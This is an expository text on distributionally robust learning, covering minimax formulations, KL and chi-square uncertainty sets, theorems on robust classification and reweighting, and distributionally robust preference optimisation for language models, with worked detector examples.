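# Distributionally robust learning when the training distribution is uncertain

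## What does it mean to learn from an uncertain training distribution?

Distributionally robust learning is a branch of machine learning that treats the distribution of the data as partly unknown. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label. For images, it describes how often each kind of image appears and how often it carries each label. Ordinary training treats the training data as representative of that distribution and looks for the model with the lowest average loss on them. A distributionally robust method starts from a set of distributions, the *uncertainty set* (many papers call it the ambiguity set), and looks for the model whose highest expected loss across the set is as low as possible. The general technique is called distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a long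 survey of the field, traces its roots to statistics, operations research and control theory.

### What ordinary training assumes

Take $n$ training examples $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its label, and a loss $\ell(\theta, z)$, the penalty that model $\theta$ incurs on example $z$. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses

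$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i).$$

The average on the right is the expected loss under the *empirical distribution* $\hat P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each training example. The user of a model wants a low expected loss on future examples, $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, Z)]$, where $P$ is the distribution that will produce them. ERM uses the first as an estimate of the second, assuming that past and future examples are independent draws from the same $P$ (the "i.i.d." assumption). Under that assumption, the average loss of any fixed model approaches its expected loss as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers. Statistical learning theory, especially Vladimir Vapnik's work, extends this result to models chosen using the data, provided the class of candidate models is not too rich.

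All of this holds for $P$ and for no other distribution.

### Three reasons for doubt

Even when the i.i.d. assumption is true, $\hat P_n$ is only a finite sample from $P$, so a model's error on the sample can differ from its true error. Minimisation makes this discrepancy worse because it favours models that happen to do well on the sample. Suppose twenty detectors all have a true error rate of 25%, and an engineer tests each on 100 images. If their mistakes are independent, the best detector in the test will show an error rate of about 17%, though its true rate is still 25%. Different fields discovered this effect separately, and Kuhn and colleagues list its names: the optimizer's curse, error maximisation, optimization bias and, in machine learning, overfitting.

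A larger sample fixes that problem, but it doesn't help when conditions change between training and use. A million more daytime photographs would make the estimate of a detector's daytime error rate very precise but add nothing to what is known about its error rate at night. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, gives changing user preferences and blacked-out sensors as causes of such changes, and says the resulting failures are often silent. His project abstract is on the *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on the risks of AI.

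The training data may also be corrupt because examples were mislabelled, garbled by a faulty instrument, or planted by someone who wants the model to fail. The statistician Peter Huber modelled this in 1964 by supposing that the observed data come from a mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$, where $P$ is the distribution of interest and $R$ is arbitrary. Future data may still follow $P$, but the training sample comes from the mixture, and a worst-case method that gives extra weight to high-loss examples may give it to the corrupt ones.

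The three problems call for uncertainty sets that behave differently. A set that guards against sampling error can shrink as data accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues note that if it shrinks to a point while the sample distribution converges to the true one, the robust problem becomes the classical one again. A set that guards against changed conditions should not shrink this way, because its proper size depends on how much conditions may change, and training data from a single set of conditions carry almost no information about that. Papers on DRO do not always specify which of these two purposes the set serves, and a radius (the number that fixes the size of the set) that suits one can be much too large or too small for the other.

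### The minimax problem

Write $\mathcal{Q}$ for the uncertainty set. Distributionally robust learning solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(\theta, Z)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the *worst-case risk* of the model $\theta$. (Careful authors write inf and sup, since a minimum or maximum may not exist.) Researchers usually describe the formula as a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary need not be a real opponent, and Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem".

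The learner first commits to a model. The adversary, who knows the model, the loss and the set $\mathcal{Q}$, then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ that gives the model the highest expected loss. The learner also knows the loss and $\mathcal{Q}$, so it can work out the adversary's reply to every model before choosing one, but it does not know which distribution it will face in the real world. The set usually surrounds a *nominal distribution*, most often $\hat P_n$, and its radius limits how far the adversary's choice can be from that distribution.

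The learner's worst-case error can depend on whether the learner or the adversary moves first. Suppose one detector errs on 10% of day images and 50% of night images, another has those figures reversed, and the adversary may choose any mix of day and night. If the learner moves first and must pick one detector, its worst-case error is 50%. If the adversary moves first, its best choice is an even mix, and the learner's error is 30%. The order stops mattering if the learner may toss a coin to choose a detector for each image, because its expected error is then 30% both by day and by night. More generally, the two orders give the same value when the loss is convex in the model, the sets of models and distributions are both convex, and one of them is compact. Several methods in this field use this equality to solve whichever version is easier.

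A computer cannot check an infinite set of distributions one by one. The standard solution is to use duality, which replaces the search for the worst distribution with a minimisation over a few auxiliary variables. For some sets, the resulting formula is only slightly harder to minimise than the ordinary average loss.

### Two detectors, by day and by night

Detector A errs on 20% of day images and 60% of night images. Those rates match a hypothetical case in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, an interview with Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago, where an image detector is right 80% of the time by day and perhaps 40% on a rainy night. Detector B is duller by day and steadier in the dark: it errs on 25% of day images and 30% of night images. If a share $q$ of the images comes from the night, the error rates are

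$$\text{A: } 0.20 + 0.40\,q, \qquad \text{B: } 0.25 + 0.05\,q.$$

| Share of night images | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 24% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% |

The training data contain 10% night images, so ERM picks A, whose error rate is 24% against 25.5% for B. Suppose the adversary can raise the night share $q$ to any value up to 50% but can't change the distribution of images within day or night. Both error rates rise with $q$, so the adversary chooses 50%. A's worst-case risk is then 40% and B's is 27.5%, so the robust choice is B. Compared with A, B's error rate is 1.5 percentage points higher if the night share stays at 10% and 12.5 points lower if it reaches 50%.

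Someone willing to put probabilities on the future night share could average over them instead of assuming an adversary. Because the two lines are straight, only the expected night share matters. A is better if it is below $q = 1/7$ (about 14%), where the lines cross, and B is better if it is above. This method works well when there is some basis for the probabilities. The worst-case rule is useful because often there is none, while a bound ("never more than half") may still be easy to defend. Kuhn and colleagues also cite psychological and neuroscientific evidence that people, and even rhesus macaques, avoid gambles with unknown odds. This explains why the rule appeals to decision-makers, but it is a weak argument for applying the rule to a pedestrian detector.

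### How large should the set be?

If the real distribution lies in $\mathcal{Q}$, the real expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case risk. This is the only guarantee, and it does not apply when the real distribution lies outside $\mathcal{Q}$.

Suppose the designer allows the night share to vary only between 5% and 12%. A's worst-case error is then 24.8% and B's is 25.6%, so the robust method picks A, just as ERM did. If half the images are dark in winter, A's error rises to 40%, because the 24.8% limit holds only when the night share stays within the designer's range.

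Now suppose the designer allows any share of night images from 0 to 100%, and a third detector, C, errs on 29% of images, day or night. B's worst-case error rate is 30%, so the minimax rule picks C. But C is better than B only when more than 80% of the images were taken at night. If a fleet of cars never does more than half its driving at night, C's error rate is 1.5 to 4 percentage points higher than B's, and the fleet never meets the conditions in which C is better.

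The worst-case criterion becomes less useful as the set of distributions grows. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) describes the two extremes. A set that holds only the true distribution gives ordinary stochastic optimisation, and a set of all distributions on the possible outcomes gives robust optimisation, where the adversary puts all its probability on the worst outcome. In the second case, with a loss of 0 or 1, every model that makes even one mistake has a worst-case risk of 1, so this risk no longer distinguishes good models from terrible ones. If the adversary may also choose the labels freely in a two-label problem, the learner can do no better than toss a coin on every input.

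The main task is therefore to choose a set of distributions between these extremes. The designer may limit how far the adversary can reweight the training examples (f-divergence sets), require every distribution to match certain averages (moment sets), or limit the average distance that probability can be moved between data points (Wasserstein balls). Each choice is an assumption about how future data can differ from past data, and solving the minimax problem does not test that assumption.

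### Terms from learning theory

A *surrogate loss* replaces the error rate during training. The error rate is hard to minimise directly because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a prediction flips, so its gradient gives no direction in which to improve. For labels $y = \pm 1$ and a model that outputs a score $f(x)$, common surrogates are the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$ and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$. Both are convex in $f(x)$, and the logistic loss is also smooth, which makes them easier to minimise. In a minimax problem, the distribution that maximises the logistic loss need not be the one that maximises the error rate.

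The *Bayes-optimal prediction* for an input $x$ is the one with the lowest expected loss given the true label probabilities $P(y \mid x)$. When all mistakes have the same loss, it is the most probable label. For example, if 70% of images that look exactly like $x$ contain a pedestrian, the Bayes-optimal prediction is "pedestrian", and no method can have an error rate below 30% on such images. If missing a pedestrian has ten times the loss of a false alarm, the Bayes-optimal prediction is "pedestrian" whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/11.

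*Fisher consistency* connects the two. A method has this property if, given the true distribution and features rich enough to represent any function, minimising its surrogate yields the Bayes-optimal predictions. Some popular surrogates lack it, such as the Crammer–Singer hinge loss when there are three or more labels. This loss penalises a model unless the correct label scores at least 1 higher than every other label. Let three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and let the model score the most likely label higher than the other two by $a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. The expected loss is $0.4(1-a) + 0.6(1+a) = 1 + 0.2a$, which is lowest at $a = 0$, where the labels tie. Minimising this loss therefore does not identify the best label, even with unlimited data.

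*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the relation of label to input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays fixed. In the detector example, the share of dark images rises, but what counts as a pedestrian does not change. If the new input distribution is available, one can reweight the training examples to resemble it; for a move from 10% to 50% night, each night image gets a weight of 5 and each day image 5/9. DRO is for cases where the weights are unknown. The harm from covariate shift also depends on the model. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions: Relating Covariate Shift to Model Misspecification*, by Wen, Yu and Greiner, addresses this connection. A system that ran detector A by day and B by night would err on 20% of day images and 30% of night images, and would do at least as well as either detector alone at every night share. Choosing between A and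 B involves a trade-off only because neither is best both by day and by night. A model that captured $P(y \mid x)$ exactly would be optimal under every distribution in the set, so the adversary would not affect which model to choose.

A *graphical model* describes a distribution over many variables by a graph whose edges mark direct dependence. The central idea is conditional independence. $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ if $P(x, y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$. For example, darkness makes drivers switch on their headlights and also makes photographs grainy, so headlights and grain are correlated. Among night images alone, in this simplified example, headlights give no further information about grain. A *directed* model has arrows and writes the joint distribution as a product of one factor per variable, $\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$. An *undirected* model has plain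 edges and multiplies non-negative functions of small groups of connected variables, then rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to 1. An adversary choosing an arbitrary distribution over 20 yes-or-no labels has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, probabilities to set, but for a chain in which only neighbouring labels interact, the tables for the 19 neighbouring pairs hold 76 numbers.

### From Wald to the 2015 grants

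The statistician Abraham Wald developed the underlying rule in papers of 1939 and 1945: rank each decision by its worst outcome, and take the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. Wald's maximin rule uses no probabilities for the unknown state of the world, and critics objected early on that it is too gloomy. Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 to compare decisions by regret, the shortfall against the best choice in hindsight. (For night shares between 10% and 50% this makes no difference to the detectors: B's largest regret is 1.5 points and A's is 12.5.)

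Herbert Scarf introduced distributions to worst-case analysis in 1958. He asked how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and maximised the expected profit under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. Robust optimisation, which A. L. Soyster introduced in 1973, dropped probabilities again and guarded against the worst value of each uncertain quantity within a set. Robust optimisation received little attention until the late 1990s. Kuhn and colleagues say that researchers returned to distributions partly because it tended to be too cautious. Rahimian and Mehrotra credit Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye with the name "distributionally robust optimization".

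In *Robust Supervised Learning* (2005), an early statement of the problem in machine learning, Drew Bagnell pointed out that applications from robotics to medical diagnosis violate the assumption that test data follow the training distribution. Unlike in the usual adversarial setup, the learner itself may influence the test distribution, within a bound. For example, how a robot steers determines what its camera records next. From this setup, Bagnell derived an algorithm that wraps around many existing supervised learners and guarantees more robust behaviour when the input distribution changes.

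Ten years later, an AI safety grant programme funded work on the idea. On 1 July 2015, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 research teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would receive grants from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Two of the projects centred on worst-case distributions.

Ziebart's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* addresses overconfidence. People become less certain when a question lies far from their experience, but statistical models often become more certain. He proposed preparing for the worst possible data that still match past observations. He planned an adversarial method for prediction under covariate shift that would penalize some mistakes more than others. He had already begun this line of work by then, as slides by Ziebart (2017) list a 2014 paper with Liu on robust classification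 under sample selection bias. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he reported that an adversarial method for drawing boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs "improves performance by over 16%" compared with the best data-augmentation method. The interview gives no baseline score and no test under changed conditions, so the figure is weak evidence of robustness to shift.

Liang's project, with a recommended grant of $255,160, proposed using minimax optimisation to learn models suitable for any target distribution within a "safe" family. He was dissatisfied with average accuracy as a measure of safety, and asked in a profile by Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, what anyone is supposed to do with a system that is 80% reliable. His plan also included tests that run while the system is in use, detect when its assumptions have failed, and trigger a fallback. A model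 trained against a "safe" family needs something like these tests because its guarantee can stop holding without any visible sign, as happens when the real distribution leaves the family.

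## What if the adversary may only reweight the training examples?

The simplest adversary changes only how much each training example counts. The worst-case risk is then a weighted average of the training losses, with more weight on the examples that the model handles badly. An *f-divergence* usually limits how far the weights may move.

Write $r(z)$ for the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of example $z$. A factor of 1 leaves the example alone, and a factor of 2 doubles its weight. The factors cannot be negative and must average 1. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the f-divergence and the uncertainty set are

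$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[f(r(Z))\right], \qquad \mathcal{Q} = \{Q : D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \le \rho\},$$

where $\rho$ is the radius. The function $f(r) = r \log r$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(r) = (r-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. Some papers halve the chi-square function, so the same set can have a radius of 0.25 in one paper and 0.125 in another.

The choice of $f$ matters most when the adversary concentrates weight on a few examples. Suppose there are a million training examples and the adversary increases the weight of one by a factor of 10,000, to 1% of the total. The new distribution has a chi-square divergence of about 100 and a KL divergence of about 0.08. A KL set of moderate radius therefore includes shifts towards very rare cases that a chi-square set of similar radius excludes.

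Neither set includes distributions that put weight on examples outside the training data. If the training data contain no night images, reweighting cannot produce any, so the worst-case risk does not measure performance at night.

### The Kullback-Leibler dual

For the KL set, duality reduces the search for the worst distribution to a search over one number. Abbreviate the loss to $\ell$, pick any $t > 0$, and let $Q_t$ be the distribution with factors $\exp(\ell/t)/\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\ell/t)]$. Taking logarithms of these factors and rearranging gives, for every $Q$,

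$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + t \log \mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\ell/t)] - t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q_t).$$

The first divergence is at most $\rho$ for any $Q$ in the set, and the last is never negative. So $t\rho + t\log\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\ell/t)]$ is an upper bound on the worst-case risk, whatever $t$ is. The lowest of these bounds is exact:

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{t > 0} \left\{ t\rho + t \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[\exp(\ell/t)\right] \right\}.$$

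Equality follows from Slater's condition, a standard condition in convex optimisation that requires one point strictly inside the constraint. The nominal distribution is such a point, since its divergence from itself is 0 and $\rho > 0$. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), which applies KL sets to spans of text in language-model training, details this step in an appendix.

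When the infimum occurs at a finite positive $t$, the worst-case distribution is $Q_t$, so each example's weight is proportional to $\exp(\ell/t)$. Here $t$ behaves like a temperature, in that the weights are nearly equal when $t$ is large and concentrate on the examples with the highest losses as $t$ falls.

### Chi-square sets and the standard deviation

For the chi-square set there is an even simpler formula. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $P$. Reweighting raises the mean by $\mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)(\ell-\mu)]$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$. The adversary reaches the limit by making $r - 1$ proportional to $\ell - \mu$:

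$$r_i = 1 + \sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{\ell_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mu + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma.$$

Minimising the worst-case risk thus means minimising the average loss plus a penalty on the standard deviation of the losses. The formula holds as long as no reweighting factor is negative, which means $\sqrt{\rho}\,(\mu - \ell_{\min}) \le \sigma$. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) gives the mirror image of this condition for problems in which the adversary lowers an average.

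If four equally weighted training examples have losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, the mean loss is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.524. With a chi-square radius of 0.25, the penalty is $0.5 \times 0.524 \approx 0.26$, so the worst-case risk is about 0.76. The adversary multiplies the last example's weight by $1 + 0.5 \times 0.9/0.524 \approx 1.86$, raising it from 0.25 to about 0.46. The formula stays exact up to a radius of about 1.7, where the first example's weight reaches zero. At a radius of 3, the adversary can put all the weight on the last example.

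| Loss of the example | Nominal weight | Chi-square, radius 0.25 | KL, radius 0.17 ($t = 1$) | Worst half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted mean** | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The last column shows *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which caps the weight of each of the $n$ examples at $1/(\alpha n)$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen fraction. The adversary assigns this maximum weight to the examples with the highest loss first, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data.

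Divergences other than chi-square also lead to a penalty on the standard deviation. For a normally distributed loss, the dual solution in Kuhn and colleagues has $t = \sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}$, which gives a worst-case KL risk of exactly $\mu + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\sigma$. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) covers smooth divergences in general. If $f$ has second derivative 1 at the point 1, then for a small radius the worst-case factors are approximately $1 + \sqrt{2\rho}\,(\ell_i - \mu)/\sigma$. All smooth f-divergences therefore give nearly the same worst-case reweighting when the radius is small, up to a rescaling of the radius, and differ only when it is large.

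### Why the error rate leaves the adversary nothing to choose

Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate, and this approach has a serious problem with that measure. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that under the zero-one loss, the worst-case risk over an f-divergence set is a monotone function of the ordinary risk. If one classifier makes fewer errors than another on the training distribution, it also has the lower worst-case risk, unless both have a worst-case risk of 1.

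The proof uses the fact that all mistakes have the same loss. If the adversary gives mistakes different factors, replacing those factors with their average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The same holds for correct predictions. The adversary therefore needs only two factors, one for mistakes and one for correct predictions, and its best choice depends on the classifier only through the error rate $e$. For a chi-square set, the worst-case risk is $e + \sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}$, capped at 1.

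With a radius of 0.25, a classifier that errs on 10% of the training distribution has a worst-case risk of 25%, and one that errs on 15% has a worst-case risk of about 33%. At a radius of 9, both risks are 100%, so the criterion no longer distinguishes the two classifiers. No radius makes the second classifier preferable, even if the first classifier's errors all fall on night images and the second's are scattered.

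Detectors A and B of the previous section err on 24% and 25.5% of the training distribution. With a chi-square radius of 0.25 over single images, their worst-case risks are 45.4% and 47.3%, so the robust criterion favors A, even though A fails on 60% of night images. The adversary has no reason to raise the share of night images in particular, because it can directly raise the weight of A's mistakes wherever they occur.

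This first theorem holds for any class of models, and for both the sample and the true distribution. Hu and colleagues point out that, as a result, anyone who sets a regularisation strength by comparing worst-case zero-one risks will choose the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

### Do surrogate losses rescue the method?

For a surrogate such as the logistic loss, the average loss no longer determines the worst-case risk. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for this case, under different assumptions.

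One of them covers the ideal limit and assumes a differentiable $f$, access to the true training distribution, and a model class that contains every measurable function. The surrogate loss must be Fisher consistent (Hu and colleagues call this "classification-calibrated") and treat the labels symmetrically. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses qualify for two labels, and softmax cross-entropy qualifies for more. Under these assumptions, the robust classifier makes the Bayes-optimal predictions for the *training* distribution wherever the adversary leaves some weight. With a KL set, this holds everywhere because the exponential weights are never zero.

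An adversary that can only reweight the training examples can make the learner less sure of the majority label, but can't make the minority label the better answer. The argument is by contradiction. Suppose 70% of images that look exactly like $x$ contain a pedestrian, and the robust classifier answers "no pedestrian". The pedestrian images then have the higher loss, so the adversary increases their weight. This makes "pedestrian" an even better answer, which contradicts the assumption that the robust classifier answers "no pedestrian".

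The remaining theorem applies to finite samples and limited model classes, including deep networks, provided the model has a single real-valued output and the loss is differentiable. At a solution of the robust problem, the weights never decrease as the loss increases. Absorbing them into the loss therefore gives a "steeper" surrogate, whose slope grows faster on badly wrong predictions, and the solution is also a stationary point of ERM with this surrogate. If the original loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, the solution is a global optimum of both problems.

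The KL set with the logistic loss shows what steeper means. Write $m$ for the margin $y f(x)$, which is positive when the score favours the correct label. At $t = 1$ the dual averages $\exp(\ell) = 1 + e^{-m}$, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. For general $t$, take an input whose more likely label has probability $p$. With unlimited features, ordinary logistic training gives that label the score $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the robust version gives it

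$$\frac{t}{1+t}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The score shrinks as $t$ falls, but its sign never changes. At $p = 0.7$ and $t = 1$, the model outputs a probability of about 60% instead of 70% and makes the same prediction.

With a limited model class, the steeper loss can change predictions, because the loss determines which errors are reduced when the model cannot fit every example. Hu and colleagues argue that this change is mostly harmful, since steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers. The theorem shows only that the robust solution also solves an ERM problem with a different surrogate loss. Whether that surrogate helps under a particular shift has to be tested empirically.

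### Restricting the shift by structure

The theorems all depend on the adversary's freedom to set the weight of each example separately. Hu and colleagues propose to remove it. The user divides the training data into categories, for instance by class label, by sub-category, or by the time and place of collection, and assumes that only the proportions of the categories can change. The examples within a category then share one factor, and for a small chi-square radius the worst-case risk is

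$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_s p_s\,(R_s(\theta) - R(\theta))^2},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary error rate, $R_s$ the error rate in category $s$, and $p_s$ the category's share of the training data. Unevenness between categories now counts against a classifier even under the zero-one loss. If day and night are the categories, a radius of 0.25 lets the night share rise from 10% to 25%. Detector A's worst-case risk is then 30% and B's is 26.25%, so the preference reverses with the same divergence and the same radius.

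Their experiments compared ERM, reweighting single examples, and reweighting categories on six data sets from the UCI repository, the MNIST digits and the 20newsgroups texts. All three methods trained linear models with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss. The two robust methods used a KL radius of 0.5. In one series of experiments, the categories were the class labels. In another, Hu and colleagues merged classes into broader ones and used the original classes as sub-categories. The table lists test error rates in per cent for half of the twelve comparisons, averaged over 50 random splits. Each cell gives the ordinary error, then the worst-case error over category proportions.

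| Data set (categories) | ERM | Single examples | Whole categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| blood (classes) | 22.4 / 62.3 | 26.7 / 53.5 | 33.4 / 36.7 |
| adult (classes) | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| satimage (classes) | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
| MNIST (classes) | 10.0 / 14.4 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 13.8 |
| letter (sub-categories) | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |
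| 20newsgroups (sub-categories) | 19.0 / 35.6 | 20.6 / 37.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |

Reweighting single examples gave a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons. Its worst-case error over categories was higher in nine, equal in one and lower in two. When Hu and colleagues measured the surrogate loss instead, each method did best on the criterion it had minimised. The optimisation therefore worked, but its advantage did not carry over from the surrogate loss to the error rate.

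Reweighting categories lowered the worst-case error in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but sometimes raised the ordinary error sharply. On the letter data with sub-categories, it lowered the worst-case error by 9 points and nearly doubled the ordinary error, from 17.5% to 34.2%. The test also favours the method, because training and evaluation used the same categories, divergence and radius. The experiments show that the method guards against the shift the user specified, but they do not test what happens when the specification is wrong.

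### Where the negative result stops

In regression, the loss at test time is normally the loss used in training, and it takes many values instead of two. A model with a loss of 0.6 on each of the four examples above has a higher average loss than the original model (0.60 against 0.50) but a lower worst-case risk at radius 0.25 (0.60 against 0.76). Here the robust criterion selects a different model than the average loss does, and it measures risk with the loss the user cares about. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that a few outliers can dominate the fit, a problem covered in a later section on corrupted data.

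Randomised predictions can also help in classification. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that a deterministic classifier with error rate $e$ has a zero-one CVaR of $\min(1, e/\alpha)$, so ERM is again optimal. They then consider five classifiers that are each right on 90% of the examples, with at least four of the five right on every example. Any one of them has an error rate of 100% on its worst tenth of the data. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no example has an expected error above 20%, and the average accuracy is still 90%. Their boosting algorithm builds such a mixture by training each new model with more weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong. On four benchmark data sets, it gave better tail performance than training a single deterministic model. Randomising helps a person who uses the system many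 times, because the errors no longer always fall on the same cases, but a patient who gets one diagnosis still gets either a right or a wrong one.

The result of Hu and colleagues also does little to weaken the case for using DRO for its other purpose, protection against sampling error. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) aims for a low expected loss on the training distribution itself, so ending up with that distribution's optimal classifier would be a success. In this line of work the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the radius is $2c/n$ for a constant $c$, the penalty is $\sqrt{2c\,\sigma^2/n}$, of the same order as the standard error of the average loss. For 10,000 examples, $\sigma = 0.52$ and $c = 2$, the penalty is about 0.01, whereas the fixed radius of 0.25 adds 0.26 at any sample size.

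Penalising the variance directly is awkward because it generally makes the objective non-convex, even when the loss is convex. The worst-case risk stays convex because it is a maximum of weighted averages of convex losses. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the method converges faster than ERM in some settings, and report lower test error than ERM on a number of classification problems. The gain comes from choosing more carefully among models that perform similarly on the sample, and is not evidence of robustness to a change in conditions.

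### Networks that fit every training example

A separate obstacle is that a neural network with far more parameters than training examples can often bring every training loss to zero, which makes the weighted average loss zero under any weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) develops this observation into theorems about all methods that repeatedly reweight the training losses, including importance weighting and most variants of DRO.

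The linear case contains the main idea. With the squared loss, each step of gradient descent adds a weighted combination of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to the parameters. Reweighting the examples changes how much of each input a step adds, but the total change always lies in the span of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one change in this span fits all the labels, so every reweighting method that reaches zero training loss from the same starting point arrives at the same model. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and a DRO method for known groups converged to the same parameters.

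For neural networks, the theorem requires very wide fully connected layers, a small learning rate, and example weights that converge to positive values. Under these conditions, the gap between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network goes to zero as the width grows. Zhai and colleagues prove corresponding results for classification. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably. These results concern very long training in an idealised regime and do not cover methods that stop early.

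### Preferences in language models

Fine-tuning on human preferences is one current use of reweighting, and it usually stops early. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), each training example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ with margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right],$$

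where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before preference training, and $\beta$ a scaling constant. The loss is low when training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The people who use the model may have different preferences from those who labelled the data, whether because of region, language or changing norms.

To guard against this, *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) places an uncertainty set around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Its KLDPO version uses a KL set, and its WDPO version uses a Wasserstein ball, which lets the adversary move data points. In practice, KLDPO fixes the temperature $\tau$ instead of the radius and weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$. WDPO adds a penalty on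 the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For policies that are log-linear in fixed features, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

Their experiments had three parts:

- A GPT-2 model learned from preferences that mixed two objectives, anger and fear, mostly in favour of fear. As the evaluation moved towards anger, DPO got much worse while both robust versions stayed stable. DPO was best when the evaluation matched the training mix.
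- A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned from pairs of equally weighted objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five evaluation objectives, three of which played no part in training.
- Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters learned from the best and worst of ten responses per prompt, again by ArmoRM's scores, and then took the six tests of a public leaderboard. For the 8-billion model, KLDPO with $\tau = 0.01$ raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22. On multistep reasoning the score fell from 0.44 to 0.36.

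The leaderboard numbers are the most precise of these results, but they measure skills, not agreement with a new group of users. The main comparison also omits scores for the models before preference training, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from KLDPO harming the models less than DPO does. The emotion experiment tests a shift in preferences most directly, but its training labels and evaluation both rely on a classifier's scores rather than people's judgments.

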